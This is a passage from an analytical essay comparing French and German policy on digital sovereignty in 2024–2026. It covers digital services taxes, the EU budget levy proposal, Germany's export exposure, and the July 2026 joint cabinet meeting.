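The clearest disagreement was over a digital services tax. Corporate tax applies to profits, and a company that sells online can record much of its profit in a country with low rates. Apple and Microsoft declared around 90% of their EU taxes in Ireland in 2025, according to a study by the British NGO Fair Tax Foundation described in *While Germany waits, big tech's tax gap grows* (Turki, 2026). A digital services tax applies instead to revenue from local users. If a platform earns €1 billion from advertising in France, a 3% tax takes €30 million, wherever the platform books its profits.

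This makes the tax hard to avoid but also rather crude. A platform with a 40% profit margin would still be very profitable, while one with a 2% margin would make a loss. Companies can also pass the cost on. After France introduced its tax, Amazon raised its fees for French merchants by a similar percentage.

Since 2019, France has levied a 3% tax on revenue from targeted advertising, online marketplaces and sales of user data. The tax applies to companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue from these services and €25 million in France. France introduced it after attempts to agree on a European tax failed, despite a French and German effort in December 2018 to rescue the proposal by limiting it to advertising. During Trump's first term, the US government prepared 25% tariffs on French cosmetics, soap and handbags in response to the French tax, but suspended them before they took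 effect.

The French government fears retaliation too. In October 2025, three weeks before the summit, the National Assembly voted to double the rate to 6%. Lescure warned during the debate that a disproportionate tax would bring disproportionate reprisals. The Assembly later rejected the whole revenue section of the budget bill, including the increase. So France was willing to keep a tax that Washington disliked, but its government was reluctant to raise it.

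Turki writes that Germany is the largest European market for technology companies that has no such levy. The coalition agreement commits Merz's government to examining one. Wolfram Weimer, the minister of state for culture and media, suggested a rate of about 10% and promised an outline by the end of 2025. A year later it had still not appeared. Weimer said the Social Democrats wanted a classic digital tax, whereas the CSU, the Bavarian sister party of Merz's CDU, would rather have nothing.

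In Berlin, Merz told journalists that his government had not yet decided what exactly to charge. He said it would ask how far a levy "might trigger reactions from the USA" only after making that decision. In June 2026, Trump again threatened tariffs on European countries that introduce digital taxes (*Trump droht Europäern bei Einführung von Digitalsteuern mit Zöllen*, 2026).

The subject came up again in November 2026 in negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed cutting the planned budget by nearly €200 billion and replacing an unpopular corporate charge with a 3% digital levy, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). The levy would cover online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, according to Rudl's *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (2026). It would apply to companies with at least €750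 million in worldwide revenue and €50 million in the EU.

After the leaders discussed the tax on 26 November, von der Leyen said that it had gathered "broad support", The Brussels Times reported. Rudl cites unnamed sources in Politico who said that Germany had recently been open to it. Merz left the summit early the next day without a deal, because he wanted deeper cuts to the budget, so his departure is weak evidence of his view of the tax. Weimer's office said only that it would examine the proposals with an open mind.

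If Germany has changed its position, the budget is a more likely reason than digital sovereignty. The German government had opposed the corporate charge, which would have hit German companies. The digital levy would fall mostly on American ones, and every euro it raised would be one less for Germany and other countries to contribute. The levy is expected to raise €5 billion a year, or about 2% of the budget. Trump's party had also done badly in the midterm elections that month, and Siegfried Mureșan, one of the European Parliament's budget negotiators, thought that this made trade threats less likely.

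The levy would do little about the dependence Macron described. Amazon would pay on its marketplace but not on its cloud services, and OpenAI would pay nothing on ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. The Fair Tax Foundation wants an EU levy that includes the cloud, but that would raise costs for European customers who have no alternative. Bitkom's *Digitalsteuer belastet Europas Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026) rejects even the narrower version as the wrong approach.

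In early December 2026, France still had its national tax and Germany had neither a levy nor a draft law. Costa's text would mainly instruct the EU institutions to start work on a directive and agree on it in 2027 if possible. EU tax laws need the consent of all 27 governments, so any one of them could still block the directive.

### Why did the two governments differ?

Exports to the United States are one explanation. In 2024 Germany sold about €161 billion of goods there, equal to almost 4% of its GDP, while France sold just under €50 billion, or less than 2%. A tariff on European cars would also hurt Bavaria and Lower Saxony far more than any French region.

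There is good evidence that this affects German policy. Merz mentioned American reactions when he discussed the levy. In a speech to German industry in June 2026, he gave the European Parliament's approval of the tariff agreement with the United States as one reason for his cautious optimism (German Federal Government, 2026). But exports can't explain everything. Italy's exports to the United States equal about 3% of its GDP, yet it has had a digital tax since 2020. Exports also explain Germany's hesitation over the tax better than its hesitation over buying European office software, where Trump's threats have been less direct.

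Bitkom's *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025), published five days before the summit, reports that 89% of German companies that import digital products or services say they depend on them. Some 57% could survive for a year at most without these imports. A chancellor who hears this from manufacturers has reason to be careful about rules that make American cloud services harder to buy.

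French companies depend on the same suppliers, though. France's competition authority found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google captured 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021. Dependence therefore helps to explain why neither government wanted to exclude American companies, but not why Macron was keener on a preference. It could even lead companies to want alternatives, because the Bitkom survey also found that trust in the United States was shrinking.

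The history of French industrial policy also explains some of Macron's language. In 1966, after the US government blocked the export of powerful computers for the French nuclear weapons programme, de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul to build a national computer industry. Postwar German governments were more inclined to set rules for competition and let companies decide what to make. Germany's long reluctance to embrace digital sovereignty fits that approach.

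But the contrast between France and Germany is easy to exaggerate. In 1975 the French government abandoned a joint venture with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands by merging its national computer maker with a company linked to the American firm Honeywell. Germany is willing to spend billions on industrial policy, as the offer to Intel shows, though its governments have cared less than French ones about who owns the factories.

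Germany's military dependence on the United States probably matters too. Germany has relied on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence, whereas France has its own nuclear deterrent and can more easily risk a quarrel with Washington. The effect of this dependence is hard to separate from that of exports, because tariffs and defence would come up in the same conversation with Trump.

None of these causes changed much between 2024 and 2026, but German policy did. The most plausible reason is Trump's return to office. His tariffs and threats made it riskier for Germany to depend on the United States, and Berlin had more reason to worry about that risk because of the same exposure that had made it cautious.

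### The July 2026 council

The two cabinets met again on 17 July 2026 at Augustusburg Palace in Brühl, near Cologne. By then the Joint Paper had given them a shared definition of digital sovereignty, and the meeting's conclusions show what each side had accepted since Toulon.

Much of the text on technology seems to reflect the German position. The German government's published version describes digital sovereignty as strengthening Europe's capacity to act independently "while preserving open markets" and cooperation with trusted partners. The two countries also promised to keep working with the leading nations in AI and to remain attractive for foreign investment. The text does not mention a European preference in buying digital technology, which Macron had demanded again at the Élysée four weeks earlier.

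The next sentences are closer to the French position. The two governments wanted to "significantly reduce dependencies on non-European tech suppliers", a firmer aim than Merz's "where achievable". They had also agreed on a joint position for the EU's talks on the Commission's technology package, which includes CADA.

On platforms, Germany came closer to what Lescure asked for in Berlin. The two governments supported full enforcement of EU laws that protect minors, especially the DSA, and encouraged the Commission to make "full and active use" of its powers over the largest platforms. They promised to work for a common European "digital majority", meaning a minimum age for social media, and to have their youth protection and media authorities meet regularly. They also asked for new guidelines on protecting elections from manipulation. These positions commit Germany to enforcement in areas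 where enforcement has broad public support. The text is much less specific about competition cases against Amazon or Microsoft, which would cost those companies more.

In the car industry, the two governments accepted "EU content requirements" as part of the Commission's plans and aimed for a joint approach by the end of the summer. Germany can therefore tolerate a form of European preference when the main competitor is Chinese. The July text contains no similar wording for the cloud, where the main competitors are American.

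The digital tax is also missing. In the closest passage, on the EU budget, both governments wanted progress on "new own resources", the EU's term for its sources of income. That left room for Costa's levy in November but did not commit Germany to it.

Merz presented the meeting in familiar terms, speaking of "encouraging innovation", support for AI and microelectronics, and much less bureaucracy, according to the German Federal Government's *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026). He also acknowledged the "sobering reality" that the two countries' joint fighter aircraft had failed for industrial reasons. France and Germany had supported that project politically for nine years, so a common position on cloud computing does not guarantee that their companies will build anything together.

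Wildberger's later statements are better evidence of a German shift than the press conference. In a 2026 interview, heise online's *Wildberger*, he said that the state must commit to European providers. In another, heise online's *Federal Digital Minister*, he asked for digital sovereignty to become a criterion in public procurement. That would give the state, Merz's "anchor customer", a lawful reason to choose a European bid. Wildberger still did not want to set Germany apart from the United States, and Techzine's *Digital sovereignty requires cooperation, not isolation* reports his view that sovereignty should not be confused with protectionism.

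The two countries' positions moved closer, and Germany moved further. It accepted a headquarters criterion, protection against extraterritorial law and a stated aim of reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, all of which France had wanted for years. France conceded mainly on wording. It signed texts about open markets and trusted partners, which was a small concession for Macron because he was already courting foreign investors for French data centres. Germany was still resisting a binding rule in September 2026, when it joined eleven other governments in opposing a strict European preference in defence projects.
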